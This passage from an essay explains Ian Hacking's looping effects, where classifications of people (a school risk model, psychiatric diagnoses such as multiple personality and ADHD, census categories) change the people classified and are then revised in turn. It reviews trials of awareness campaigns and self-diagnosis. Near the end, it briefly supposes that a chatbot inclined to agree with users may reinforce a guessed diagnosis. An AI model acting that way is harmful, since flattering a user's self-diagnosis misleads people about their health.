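# Looping effects when AI systems classify people at population scale

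## What a looping effect is, step by step

A looping effect is a cycle in which a classification changes the people it covers, and that change then leads someone to revise the classification. The philosopher Ian Hacking coined the term in the 1990s while studying psychiatric diagnosis, child abuse and the idea of a poverty line. He was thinking of classification by doctors, psychologists and statisticians. Lenders, employers and schools now use statistical models for much of this sorting, and engineers often rebuild those models from records of the people earlier versions sorted.

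The cycle is easiest to follow in a single case. The one below is invented.

### A school district labels its pupils

A school district wants to predict, by the time its pupils are thirteen, which of them will leave school without graduating. It has ten years of records showing former pupils' absences, marks and suspensions, and whether they graduated. An analyst uses a computer to find the pattern in those records that best separates pupils who graduated from those who left early. The records are the training data, and the pattern is a model. Given a current pupil's record, the model produces a score, here the estimated percentage chance that the pupil will leave early.

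To turn scores into groups, the district has to choose a cutoff, say 50 percent, and call everyone at or above it "at risk". The model and cutoff together make a classifier, a rule that assigns people to categories from recorded data. If x is a pupil's record and s(x) is the score, the rule labels the pupil whenever s(x) ≥ 50. Scores and cutoffs can also classify people without AI. The body mass index, for example, is a score calculated as weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Hacking (2006) points out in *Kinds of People*, a lecture to the British Academy, that the World Health Organization settled on cutoffs of 25 for "overweight" and 30 for "obese" only in 1998.

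For example, a pupil named Dana missed 22 days of school last year. In the training data, 60 of every 100 pupils with records like Dana's left early, so the model gives Dana a score of 60 and the district applies the label.

The label can affect Dana in two ways, through knowledge and through treatment. Dana learns about the label when a counsellor explains what "at risk" means and a letter goes to the parents. The district treats Dana differently by assigning a tutor, moving Dana to a smaller maths group, and phoning home after every absence. This treatment can affect a pupil who never hears the label.

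Next, Dana's self-understanding, conduct or results may change, and any of these can change without the others. Dana may conclude that some people just don't finish school, and stop handing in homework. Dana may instead take offence and work harder. Dana's results may also improve simply because the tutor is good.

The records then change, but they can change even if pupils' behavior doesn't. A district that phones about every absence will probably also count absences more carefully. Hacking describes the same difficulty with autism. The first attempt to count autistic children, in London, found 4.5 in every 10,000, and by 2006 some counts were as high as 40. Researchers could not agree whether autism had become more common or whether doctors had widened the definition and become more alert to it.

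The last step is revision. After three years, the district retrains the model by fitting it again to newer records, which now include pupils whom the first version labelled. Suppose the tutoring helped, and only 40 of every 100 pupils with records like Dana's now leave early. Engineers call this kind of change drift. The term covers changes in the incoming records, written P(x), and changes in how likely an outcome y is for a given record, written P(y | x). Here P(y | x) has changed. The retrained model gives Dana's younger brother, who has the same 22 absences, a score of 40, which is below the cutoff, so he gets no tutor. If tutoring was what kept such pupils in school, the share of his group who leave early will climb back towards 60 in 100, and the model will label them again after the next retraining.

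The district might instead revise the category, for instance by splitting "at risk" into one group for attendance and another for marks. Either way, the loop is complete, and the next year's pupils face a different classification from the one Dana faced.

### Making up people

Hacking developed the idea of looping from an earlier one, "making up people", which comes from a talk given in 1983 and printed in 1986. *Kinds of People* (Hacking 2007), the enlarged text of the lecture, explains the phrase as the way a new scientific classification may bring into being a new kind of person. To avoid implying that naming a kind of person is enough to create one, Hacking separates two statements, with multiple personality as the standing example. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. The second is that in 1955 this was not yet a way to be a person: nobody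 experienced themselves in those terms, or dealt with family, employers and counsellors in those terms, and by 1985 some people did. Hacking defends the second statement as the one that describes how looping occurs.

The school case shows why the second statement is better. Pupils left school early long before anybody scored them. The district added the category of "at-risk pupil". A pupil in this category has a file, a tutor and a counsellor, and the pupil's parents use the same vocabulary when they compare experiences with other parents.

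Hacking's 1986 essay already contained both halves of the loop. Tekin (2014), in *The Missing Self in Hacking's Looping Effects*, quotes its description of two "vectors". In the first, a community of experts labels people from above. In the second, the labelled person's behaviour presses from below and creates a reality that the experts have to face. Hacking's 1995 essay on looping joined the two. In its words, "New sorting and theorizing induces changes in self-conception and in behaviour", and those changes then require revised classifications, which change people again.

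The same essay considers how a name can affect people in ways that physical force cannot. Calling mud "mud" makes no direct difference to the mud, though somebody may go on to mould it. Calling a person by the name of a kind can also lead others to reward or jail them. But the person may learn of the name and not want to be that kind of person, since names for kinds of people often imply a moral judgment. Even a person who doesn't care about the name may find that others now treat them differently.

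### Interactive and indifferent kinds

Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, turned this into two technical terms, "interactive kind" and "indifferent kind." The members of an interactive kind can change because somebody has placed them in it, while the members of an indifferent kind cannot. "Quark" is indifferent because quarks do not learn that they are quarks and act accordingly. "Woman refugee" is a legal category that boards, schools, social workers and refugees themselves all use. It is interactive because a woman may learn that she belongs to it and adjust what she does. The word "interactive" describes the category, not the people in it.

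After reading an early draft, the anthropologist Mary Douglas suggested that microbes might be part of a loop too. Doctors classify some microbes as harmful and attack them with drugs, the microbes evolve resistance, and the doctors then need new categories for the resistant strains. Hacking replied that microbes adapt, but not because they are aware of what people are doing to them. Drabek (2010), in *Interactive Classification and Practice in the Social Sciences*, objects that this reply changes the subject, because the distinction was supposed to concern ways of classifying and the reply appeals to the nature of the thing classified.

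A further difficulty is that some of Hacking's own examples do not require people to know how they are classified. Hacking allows that refugee women who speak no English may still acquire the characteristics of women refugees because of how others classify them. Schools once put "hyperactive" children in classrooms designed to remove every stimulus, with curtained windows, bare walls and a teacher in a plain black dress. The classification could affect these children even if they never heard the word. Tekin finds Hacking inconsistent because he sometimes treats awareness, a changed self-concept and changed behaviour as each enough for a loop, and sometimes requires all three.

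The critics seem right that a loop does not require each person in it to know the label. Awareness still matters because it allows responses that treatment alone does not, such as rejecting the label. Drabek gives the example of an American who reads about American individualism, dislikes the description and tries to develop more communal values. If enough readers did the same, the description would become less true because people had read it.

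Hacking later gave up the idea that interactive kinds form a distinct class, writing in a footnote, "Interaction, yes, but interactive kinds as a distinct class, no." The term is still useful for a category that can change its members, as long as nobody treats it as a sharp border between the human and the natural sciences. The idea of the looping effect survived this change. Allen (2021) describes the effect without mentioning awareness: membership of a kind changes the members or their environment, those changes alter the kind, and the process starts again.

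### Five interacting elements

A looping effect involves more than a name and the people named. Hacking admits that he has written as though names worked by themselves, and he corrects this with a list of five elements, which he calls "truly banal". The list is still useful because it shows the many points at which a loop can start or stall.

| Element | In the school district |
|---|---|
| Classification | "At risk", and the cutoff that defines it |
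| People | The pupils at or above the cutoff |
| Institutions | The schools, the district office, the tutoring service |
| Knowledge | What analysts and parents believe about absences and leaving early |
| Experts | The analysts and counsellors whose judgement the district trusts |

Hacking uses "knowledge" to mean whatever the experts teach and apply at the time, including their mistakes. He insists that assumptions later regarded as ghastly errors interact with people just as much as sound ones do. Likewise, the tutor still comes and the letter still goes home even if the model's score overstates Dana's risk.

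Hacking's 2006 lecture also uses a school example, in which bureaucracies in most prosperous countries pick out young children with developmental problems and send them to special services. The bureaucracies present this system as an objective way to find out who needs help, but its criteria also help determine what it is to belong to a category such as "autistic". Hacking calls this an ongoing feedback effect. He adds that people in a category can push back. Through gay pride, for example, homosexuals took back some control of their classification from doctors, who had long held it.

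### Half a loop and a whole one

Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, separates two claims. The first is that classifications change the experience and behaviour of the people they cover, which Tsou calls classificatory feedback and thinks nearly universal. The second is that the classification must then change to keep up with those people. A looping effect requires both, and the second does not follow from the first. A diagnosis of depression will change the person who receives it, but psychiatrists may have no reason to alter the criteria for depression as a result. Tsou argues that Hacking was too quick to see a looping effect whenever a label changed somebody.

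Tsou counts a case as a full loop only if a significant number of people change, they change in a uniform way, and the change makes the criteria or the stereotype out of date. Uniformity matters because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 pupils would have left early. Suppose the label prompts 20 of those 60 to stay, and discourages 20 of the other 40 so badly that they leave. The label has changed what 40 pupils do, which is classificatory feedback on a large scale, but there is no looping effect. Sixty pupils still leave, so an analyst who looks only at the overall rate will find nothing to correct.

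The second half can also occur without the first. If the district raises its cutoff because it can no longer pay for tutors, it has revised the category, but the pupils did not cause the revision.

Tsou may not be entirely fair to Hacking. Tsou reads Hacking as saying that human classifications must always undergo revision, but concedes in a note that the 1995 essay may support a weaker claim, that some must. On either reading, it is worth distinguishing a label's effect on people from the effect of their changes on the label. Each needs its own evidence, since showing that a label changed people does not show that their changes then altered the label.

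Even the first half is hard to establish. Tekin observes that a person with a psychiatric diagnosis may change because of what they learn about it, the course of the illness, or the treatment, and that these causes are hard to distinguish. Similarly, if Dana's marks fall after the letter goes home, the cause may be the letter, the slower maths group, or whatever trouble at home led to the 22 absences. Comparing pupils who scored 51 with pupils who scored 49 would help, since the two groups are nearly alike apart from the label, but it would not show whether the letter or the maths group was responsible.

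### Labelling theory, self-fulfilling prophecy and Goodhart's law

Labelling theory is one of several older ideas that overlap with looping. It comes from the sociology of deviance, above all from Edwin Lemert in the 1950s and Howard Becker in the 1960s. It holds that treating somebody as a delinquent can push them further into delinquency, by cutting them off from ordinary company and work and by changing how they see themselves. This is classificatory feedback, but the theory does not require the category "delinquent" to change in return.

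In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief about a situation prompts behaviour that makes the belief come true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it is unsound and all withdraw their money. The outcome confirms the belief, so nobody has a reason to revise it. A looping effect, by contrast, can either fulfil a prediction or prevent it from coming true. Dana's score might bring about the early exit it predicts, or the tutoring might prevent that exit, which would make the prediction self-negating.

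Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. Suppose the district rewards schools for having few pupils with more than twenty absences. Some schools will start recording absences as "study leave". The count then stops predicting much, although no pupil has changed. Goodhart's law is about measures, and a measure may have to be revised even if nobody has come to see themselves differently.

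### Population scale

In 1999, Hacking briefly wondered whether people might become aware of how machines classify them, but he set the question aside as not pressing. It is more pressing now, largely because of scale. A classifier works at population scale when one rule, or a few rules built alike, sorts most of the people in a very large group. The number of people matters mainly because of two things that come with it.

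One is uniformity. A thousand counsellors will judge Dana's record somewhat differently, and their mistakes will partly cancel out. A single model makes the same mistake about every pupil with that record, and they all get the same treatment. This does not guarantee that the pupils respond alike, but it makes Tsou's condition easier to meet. The other is the lack of outsiders. Once a classifier covers nearly everybody, most of the records available for retraining come from people it has already classified, and few unclassified people remain to show what would have happened without it.

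Credit-scoring models already rate most adults in the United States. In August 2025, YouTube began introducing a machine-learning model that estimates which of its American users are under eighteen, whatever birth date they gave. YouTube applies its teenage settings to those users. Adults the model mistakes for teenagers have to prove their age to get the ordinary settings back.

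## How a diagnosis changes the person who receives it

Psychiatric diagnosis is a good place to study the first half of the loop, because patients usually hear the label and somebody explains it to them. The two books Hacking devoted to a single kind of person are both about psychiatric diagnoses, one on multiple personality and the other on fugue.

Suppose Dana's counsellor refers Dana to a psychiatrist, who diagnoses attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition marked by lasting inattention, restlessness or impulsiveness that interferes with ordinary life. Dana's brain is the same after the appointment, but Dana may see it differently. Dana has always lost things, as most people do, but now sees a lost book as a symptom. Dana therefore notices the next lost book, and probably doesn't notice the weeks when nothing goes missing.

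People can accept someone else's account of their symptoms. *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts*, a review of experiments by Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues, describes a study in which participants filled in a questionnaire about psychological symptoms. A week later, the researchers showed them some of their answers, having secretly raised some of the scores for emotional distress, and asked them to explain each one. Participants accepted the false scores as their own, and after another week they reported more distress on those items than on the unaltered ones.

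A diagnosis also changes how people see their past. Dana now sees the carelessness described in old school reports as an early sign of ADHD. That may well be right, but Dana would probably find such signs even if it were wrong, since most children are sometimes careless. *The Missing Self in Hacking's Looping Effects* traces this point to a 1995 essay in which Hacking argued that new classifications change even how people remember their past.

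The diagnosis comes with a script, a set of expectations about what people with the condition do and feel. Dana can learn it from a leaflet or from other people with ADHD, who also offer company and practical advice. The diagnosis also changes how others treat Dana. A teacher who thought Dana was lazy may allow extra time in tests or stop expecting much.

A diagnosis's name may have little effect by itself. Smith, Cvejic and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of alternative terminology for depression on help‐seeking intention*, asked 676 Australian adults to imagine telling a family doctor about exhaustion, poor sleep and drinking after work. In versions assigned at random, the doctor called this depression, burnout or "functional impairment syndrome" (a term the researchers made up), or gave it no name. The name had no overall effect on whether people said they would seek help, or on how much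 stigma they felt. People who read "depression" rated the condition 0.48 points more serious on a seven-point scale than people who read no name, and were more willing to tell their boss than people who read "burnout". But these participants only read a word in a story, without the therapists, fellow patients and years of getting used to a diagnosis that patients with multiple personality disorder had.

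### Multiple personality

A person with multiple personality disorder appears to have two or more separate personalities that take turns in control, often with no memory of one another. The diagnosis was once very rare. *Beyond the Impasse* notes a number of cases around 1900 and hardly any reports between 1920 and 1970. *Rewriting the Soul*, Hacking's 1995 history, gives about ten known cases for the fifty years before 1972 and some six thousand by 1986. Merskey (1995), in *Multiple Personality Disorder and False Memory Syndrome*, cites an estimate of about 200 cases worldwide before 1980. These figures cover different periods and none comes from a population survey, so they can't give a growth rate, but they all indicate a very steep rise.

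Many diagnoses of multiple personality followed the publication of *Sybil* in 1973. The book, by the journalist Flora Rheta Schreiber, is about a woman with sixteen personalities and her psychiatrist, Cornelia Wilbur. Schreiber attributed the personalities to terrible abuse by the patient's mother. The book became a bestseller and then a film. Women wrote to Schreiber to thank her for helping them see that they were "multiples" too, and psychiatrists began to find cases among their own patients. Frank Putnam, who wrote a leading textbook on the disorder, said that *Sybil* served as a template for understanding other patients.

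Herbert Spiegel, a hypnosis specialist who had also seen the patient, gave a different account of her in an interview with Mikkel Borch-Jacobsen for The New York Review of Books. She once asked Spiegel whether he wanted her to "be Helen", and explained that Wilbur had given that name to a feeling of hers. Spiegel told her it wasn't necessary, and with him she preferred not to be Helen. He concluded that Wilbur had turned parts of the patient's life into personalities by naming them. The patient had also read *The Three Faces of Eve*, a 1957 book about an earlier case, so she already knew how a person with several personalities was supposed to behave.

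Spiegel was speaking in 1995, some thirty years after the events, and was unsure even of when he first met the patient. But Schreiber's own book contains a 1959 letter in which she told Wilbur, "I do not have any multiple personalities", and admitted to pretending. Schreiber presented the letter as a symptom of denial. Paris (2019), in *Dissociative identity disorder*, goes further than Spiegel. He calls Schreiber's book an almost complete fraud and says that transcripts of the therapy show Wilbur imposing the story on her patient. Paris firmly opposes the diagnosis, which he considers a medical fad.

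The disputed case matters more because later patients changed in step with what therapists expected. According to Hacking, the first patients of the 1970s had two or three personalities each, and within a decade the average was seventeen. Therapists tried to draw out more personalities as part of the treatment. They also came to believe that the disorder was caused by sexual abuse in early childhood, which patients had forgotten, and patients then recovered such memories. Some patients later developed animal personalities. The standard description of the disorder came to include these changes, so the next patients and therapists worked from a different description.

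The woman known as Eve went through this change. In the 1950s, her two doctors found three personalities in her. According to Hacking, she later rejected those doctors, joined the new movement of patients and therapists, and developed twenty-two personalities and memories of child abuse. One of the doctors denied that the movement's patients had multiple personality.

Merskey reports a survey of 175 Canadian psychiatrists in which 68 percent had never made the diagnosis and 41 percent had never seen a case, which suggests that a small number of doctors made a large number of the diagnoses. Cases would cluster this way if believers in the disorder were creating it, but also if they were the only doctors who knew what to look for. The growing number of personalities per patient is better evidence that doctors were creating the disorder, since doctors who were only getting better at spotting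 an existing condition had no obvious reason to find more personalities in each patient. A defender could reply that therapists who searched for longer found more, but this doesn't easily explain Eve, who had already been treated by two doctors interested in exactly this question.

The multiple personality movement had annual meetings, weekend courses for therapists and regular appearances on American talk shows. In 1991 Hacking visited a "split bar", a bar for people with the diagnosis, although he had written in 1986 that there would never be such bars in the way that there were gay bars.

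The American Psychiatric Association officially recognized multiple personality in 1980, when it added the diagnosis to the third edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the standard handbook of American psychiatry. In the fourth edition, published in 1994, the association renamed it dissociative identity disorder. The new criteria mention "identities or personality states" and require gaps in memory too large to be ordinary forgetting. The association also removed the word "full" from the requirement that a personality take full control of the person's behaviour, so partial control was enough. Merskey, who thought the diagnosis should be dropped altogether, wondered how personalities could share control while one of them lost its memory.

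In Tsou's strict sense, a looping effect occurs when changes in the people make the category out of date. The growth in the number of personalities during the 1970s and 1980s looks like one, because patients changed in the same direction and experts rewrote their description to match. The renaming is a less clear case. Merskey describes it as a modest response to critics, which would mean that a quarrel among doctors caused it, at least in part. The renaming also seems to have affected patients. Hacking observes that afterward doctors no longer expected patients to have several wholly distinct personalities, and patients no longer arrived with them.

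Research interest then fell. Paris counted articles in MEDLINE, a database of medical research, and found 39 on the disorder in the 1970s, 212 in the 1980s, 391 in the 1990s and 179 in the 2000s. *The Classification of Hysteria and Related Disorders* cites a count that fell even more sharply, to about a quarter of its late-1990s peak within a few years, while articles on 25 other psychiatric disorders held steady or slowly increased. These counts measure researchers' interest, and patients may have gone on suffering unrecorded. Paris accepts that dissociation is a real symptom, but disputes that therapists were right about what caused it and what form it took.

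People who use the label "dissociative identity disorder" (DID) are still changing the category. Gauld, Espi and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory hypotheses of the ecology of new clinical presentations*, argue that the "DID" young people now bring to psychiatrists has little in common with the disorder in the manuals, and they propose treating the two as separate. If psychiatrists agreed, the people who use the label would have prompted another revision.

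### The men who walked away

Hacking's other case is the fugue epidemic, which is useful to study because it is over. In 1887 Philippe Tissié, a young doctor in Bordeaux, published a thesis about Albert Dadas, a gas fitter who kept leaving his home and job to walk very long distances. Dadas would come to himself in distant cities, once in Moscow, with little idea of how he had got there. Other French doctors soon reported similar patients, nearly all of them men, and called the condition fugue, French for "flight". The epidemic lasted until about 1909, and then the diagnosis faded.

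Hacking calls fugue a transient mental illness, meaning one that exists only at certain times and places, and compares the conditions that support it to an ecological niche. His 1998 book *Mad Travelers* describes four features of this niche. Doctors were already arguing about hysteria and epilepsy, so they had existing diagnoses to consider for the new patients. Travel fascinated the French public, who admired tourism and feared vagrancy. France had conscription, and police checking papers for deserters were likely to notice a wandering man. Fugue also let working men escape their lives when they had few other ways to do so.

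Britain and the United States had no peacetime conscription at the time, and fugue never became common there. So for the diagnosis to spread, doctors had to believe in it, men had to have a reason to wander, and someone had to stop them and ask who they were. No one knows how many Frenchmen walked away from their jobs before 1887, because no doctor was collecting such cases. Better record-keeping must explain some of the epidemic, but Hacking claims that after Tissié, unhappy men also had a recognised way to leave.

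### Autism and ADHD

The category of autism has changed enormously, although few people doubt that autism is real and some philosophers argue that conditions with a biological basis resist looping. Multiple personality and fugue are easier cases for a theory of looping, because many people doubt that they were ever real disorders.

The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler coined the word "autism" in 1908 for the withdrawn behaviour of some of his schizophrenic patients, and in 1943 Leo Kanner used it for a rare condition of early childhood. Thirty years later psychiatrists still had a narrow picture of an autistic child. Then some of those children grew up, learned to use language almost fully and described their lives. Other adults who had never been diagnosed recognised themselves in the descriptions. In 1981 the British psychiatrist Lorna Wing introduced the name Asperger's syndrome into English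 for people with autistic traits but few difficulties in learning to speak. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM, added Asperger's in 1994 and merged it into a single autism spectrum in 2013.

Hacking applies his two statements about multiple personality to high-functioning autism and gets a different result. It would be absurd to say that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950, since there surely were some. But nobody then could live as one, or explain themselves to an employer in those terms. If he is right, looping can occur even when experts didn't invent the condition. The category can change how people who already had the condition live, and what they say about it can then change the category.

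Researchers can't easily tell how much of the rise in diagnoses comes from people describing themselves differently, and how much from wider criteria, better detection or a real increase in the condition. They can separate some of these causes by holding one fixed while the others change.

Denmark adopted new diagnostic criteria in 1994, and from 1995 its national register also included outpatients. In 2015, Stefan Hansen and colleagues estimated that these two changes explained about 60 percent of the rise in autism diagnoses among Danish children born between 1980 and 1991. In a Swedish study published the same year, Sebastian Lundström and colleagues compared official diagnoses with parents' answers to the same questions about their children's symptoms, asked year after year. Among children born between 1993 and 2002, the share with autistic symptoms stayed level while diagnoses rose steadily.

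The Swedish result is strong evidence against a large real increase over those years. It also counts against the idea that parents had simply begun to report more symptoms, because their answers would then have shown an increase. It doesn't distinguish better detection from a lower threshold, since in both cases a child with unchanged symptoms enters the register. The severity of newly diagnosed children's symptoms can help distinguish these two explanations. If doctors are finding children they used to miss, average severity should stay about the same, but if they have lowered the threshold, it should fall. The same Swedish group later found that it had fallen among children aged seven to twelve.

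The causes of a change in diagnoses are harder to separate for ADHD, particularly in adults. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association raised the age by which symptoms must have appeared from seven to twelve, and lowered the number of symptoms of inattention or hyperactivity required in adults from six to five. An adult with five symptoms that began at age ten could therefore newly qualify for a diagnosis with the same symptoms as before. Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Inform and do no harm*, describe ADHD as both overdiagnosed and underdiagnosed, with doctors more likely to overlook it in women and in adults generally. Self-description also matters more than with small children, since many adults go to a clinic because they already suspect they have ADHD, and most of the evidence is what they say about themselves. Statistical tests can check whether people have begun to answer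 symptom questions differently, but a more direct approach is to change what people know about a condition and observe the effect.

### A randomized trial of ADHD awareness

Sandra and colleagues did this with 215 students and other young adults at the University of Toronto Scarborough. All were between 18 and 25, had never had a psychiatric diagnosis, and had scored below 18 out of 24 on a standard ADHD screening questionnaire. They believed they were helping to improve health workshops for the university.

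The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three half-hour workshops, held in small groups. One workshop, about ADHD, used material from well-known advocacy organisations, including statistics, "hidden signs" of the disorder and a video in which an advocate described her own diagnosis. At the end, participants wrote about whether they related to the symptoms and whether they might have ADHD. The control workshop was about sleep and dreams.

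The third workshop combined the ADHD material with "nocebo education". In a nocebo effect, the reverse of a placebo effect, people notice or develop symptoms because they expect to. Before the ADHD material, these participants heard a ten-minute explanation of how this happens, with an example from daily life. Afterwards they also wrote about what else might explain their symptoms.

Before the workshop, right after it and a week later, everyone rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share who answered 3 or higher.

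| Workshop | Before | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with nocebo education | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep (control) | 29% | 27% | 30% |

Compared with the control workshop, the ADHD workshop had a standardised effect of 0.80 on the ratings right afterwards (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.02) and 0.50 a week later (0.28 to 0.72). An effect of 1 is roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread, so these are large effects for half an hour of teaching. With nocebo education, the effect was 0.45 right afterwards (0.23 to 0.67) and 0.16 a week later (−0.06 to 0.38).

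A week later, people from the ADHD workshop reported about as many ADHD symptoms overall as the control group, with a standardised difference of 0.09 (−0.10 to 0.27). Memory failures and general distress did not differ either. There was a small difference on the inattention questions alone, which the researchers attributed to differences between the groups before the workshop. People with more symptoms at the start were no more likely than others to raise their ratings, though we would expect them to be if the workshop had mainly helped people with mild ADHD to recognise it.

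This is good evidence that information about a category can lead people to place themselves in it. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and only 12 participants guessed that the study had a hidden purpose. But some of the conclusions are a little too strong. The 58 percent includes people who chose 3, the midpoint of the scale, and so neither agreed nor disagreed. The typical participant moved from "strongly disagree" to that midpoint. The word "false" is also too strong for some participants' self-diagnoses, because the study admitted people with scores up to 17, and scores of 14 and above on the screening questionnaire indicate risk.

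The researchers say that nocebo education eliminated the effect after a week, but the data are also compatible with an effect that only shrank. When the researchers left out the 12 suspicious participants, the remaining effect was 0.20 instead of 0.16, and the interval still reached above 0.4. The nocebo group also had a different writing exercise, which invited them to think of other explanations just before they rated themselves, so the effect of the education can't be separated from that of the exercise. Nearly a fifth of the 262 randomized participants are missing from the results.

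A single question can't distinguish somebody who now sees their whole life in terms of ADHD from somebody who thinks, on reflection, that they might have it. The researchers also didn't ask whether people told their friends or saw a doctor. A week is too short to test the more worrying idea that people who think they have a disorder gradually come to behave as if they do. The symptom questionnaire normally covers six months, and the researchers had to shorten this to seven days. No one in the study received a diagnosis, or the treatment and changed responses from family and teachers that come with one.

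It is also unclear who is most susceptible. Foulkes and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with the trial, report that participants with a less stable sense of who they were were more likely to diagnose themselves. In the trial's own paper, this trait did not alter the workshop's effect. Both findings could be true if such people are more likely to diagnose themselves whichever workshop they attend.

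### Prevalence inflation and concept creep

In 2023 Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis, which holds that campaigns to raise awareness of mental illness may be contributing to the rise in reports of it. Some people report problems they used to hide or fail to recognise, which is welcome. But others start to interpret ordinary distress as a disorder, and this may make them worse, for instance if they begin to avoid whatever makes them anxious. If governments respond to the higher numbers with more campaigns, reports can rise further.

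In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam used the term "concept creep" to describe how psychological terms for harm and illness, such as "trauma" and "bullying", have spread to new kinds of events and to milder ones. As a category widens, more people can recognize themselves in it, and their milder cases then become part of what everyone understands by the word.

Most experiments show that information about mental health changes how people label experiences, but not that it changes their symptoms. In research reviewed by Foulkes and colleagues, people who read a broad definition of trauma were more likely to call a violent film clip traumatic than people who read a narrow one, but watching it didn't cause them more symptoms of distress. A social media post that presented anxiety as common made readers more likely to think that they had, or would have, an anxiety disorder, but it didn't make them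 more anxious. Foulkes and colleagues acknowledge that some of these findings show little more than that participants had read the material. People who have just read that anxiety disorders are common are likely to repeat that when asked.

False information about a person's own condition seems to affect them more than general information does, as with the secretly raised questionnaire scores. In another experiment, people with depressive symptoms took a fake biological test, and some were told that a chemical imbalance was the cause. They became more pessimistic about recovery than those told they had no imbalance, and had less faith in talking therapy compared with drugs. A medical diagnosis is also a personal result, so it is harder to dismiss than a poster.

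There is also some evidence of harm outside the laboratory. In a trial across 153 schools with 12,166 pupils, those given mental health awareness lessons had more symptoms of anxiety and low mood nine to twelve months later. A review of school programmes based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy found at least one negative effect in a third of the high-quality trials. That figure overstates the harm, because a trial that measures many outcomes will sometimes find a negative effect by chance. On average, school programmes have small benefits that don't last. Many teach exercises as well as facts, so the label may not be what causes the harm.

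It is fairly well established that being aware of a label makes people more likely to apply it to themselves. It is uncertain whether the label then makes them ill, and nobody has shown how much either process adds to national rates of mental illness.

### What people gain from a diagnosis

None of this would justify keeping diagnoses from people. People usually need a diagnosis to get treatment, and often to get extra time in exams or changes at work. It can be a relief to learn that a lifelong difficulty has a name and is not a moral failing. Campaigns also have benefits. A review of 15 campaigns in eight countries, cited by Foulkes and colleagues, found that they improved attitudes to people with mental illness, although some of the studies were weak. In Ontario, young people made more visits to doctors for mental health reasons in the two months after a national campaign spread on Twitter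 in February 2012.

Self-diagnosis is often right, too. Underhill and Foulkes (2024), in *Self-Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, mention a study of people who had no diagnosis of depression or generalised anxiety disorder but thought they should have one. Their symptoms were about as severe as those of people with a professional diagnosis. Underhill and Foulkes also analysed 1,195 Reddit comments about self-diagnosis, excluding those only about ADHD or autism. Some commenters defended it as a way for people to understand themselves when they can't afford or get an appointment. Others complained that it becomes self-fulfilling, or that so many people now claim a disorder that nobody believes those who have one. The comments are evidence of attitudes and can't show how often any of this happens.

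The same campaign can therefore help one person and harm another. Somebody with untreated depression who recognises it and gets effective help is clearly better off. Somebody who is unhappy for ordinary reasons, concludes that she has depression and stops trying to improve things is probably worse off. Somebody who correctly concludes that she has depression but spends a year on a waiting list may not be much better off. Most of the experiments measure only whether people adopt the label, which all three of these people do.

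### AI systems as sources of labels

People used to get diagnostic labels mainly from doctors, books and each other. Now they can also get them from AI systems. An automated screening tool computes a score from a person's answers, or from data such as voice recordings, and compares it with a cutoff, so it is a classifier like the one in Dana's school district. A chatbot usually has no explicit cutoff. When someone describes a problem, its reply may name a disorder and give reasons why it fits.

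There is little direct evidence on how labels from AI systems affect the people who receive them. None of the eleven experiments that Foulkes and colleagues review used a chatbot as the source of the label. Sandra and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a fifth of people use ChatGPT for health information. They suggest testing nocebo education in chatbots, but their trial used a human speaker in a classroom.

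In the closest experiment in the review, participants completed a questionnaire about their symptoms, and very simple software immediately showed them feedback that exaggerated some of the symptoms. When they filled in the same questionnaire again, their ratings rose for the exaggerated symptoms and stayed the same for the others. So people can revise an account of their own symptoms without a trusted therapist. But they completed both questionnaires in the same session, and some may just have been trying to be consistent with the feedback.

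A German trial published in 2024 tested real automated screening over a longer period, with a more reassuring result. Sebastian Kohlmann and colleagues screened people for depression online and randomly assigned nearly 1,200 who screened positive to receive either automated feedback about the result or no feedback. Six months later, depression had eased by about the same amount in both groups. On average, the feedback did not worsen people's depression, but it also failed to reduce it as intended.

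Mistakes matter more when screening covers a whole population. If 5 percent of 10,000 people have a disorder, a tool that correctly flags 80 percent of those who have it and correctly clears 90 percent of those who don't will flag 400 of the 500 people with the disorder and 950 of the 9,500 without it. About 70 percent of the people flagged therefore don't have the disorder. A doctor can correct these errors at a follow-up appointment. Without one, those 950 people are left with a personal result indicating that they may have the disorder, and similar information changed how people reported their symptoms in the experiments.

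Chatbots, like therapists, can influence how people respond to a possible diagnosis. Sybil behaved differently with Wilbur, who wanted her to be Helen, than with Spiegel, who did not. A person who asks a chatbot "Could this be ADHD?" has already suggested an answer, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may strengthen a guess that a sceptical doctor would have questioned. A chatbot could instead mention ordinary explanations such as poor sleep and stress every time, which busy doctors don't always do. Because millions of people may use the same model, either tendency would affect far more people than one therapist's habits.

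Researchers could test this with a fairly ordinary trial. They would randomly assign people with mild complaints to a chatbot that names a possible disorder, one that discusses the same complaints without naming anything, or one that also explains the nocebo effect. They would need to follow participants for at least a year. Clinicians who did not know which chatbot each person had used should assess the symptoms, so that the results did not depend only on how people had learned to describe themselves.

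## How a census category forms the group it counts

A census office presents the same categories to a whole country at once, whereas a psychiatrist labels one patient at a time. The office then publishes how many people chose each category. Governments use those numbers to share out money, jobs and seats in parliament, so the categories on the form can affect who gets them.

In the usual loop, officials print a category on the census form and respondents choose it. A government can then attach a grant, a quota or a voting district to the count. This gives people in the category a reason to organise under its name, and their organisations can cite the count when they ask for more. When officials plan the next form, the organisations lobby them about its wording. The loop depends on people seeing the category's name, and people scored by a hidden model often do not see theirs.

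### Caste and rank in British India

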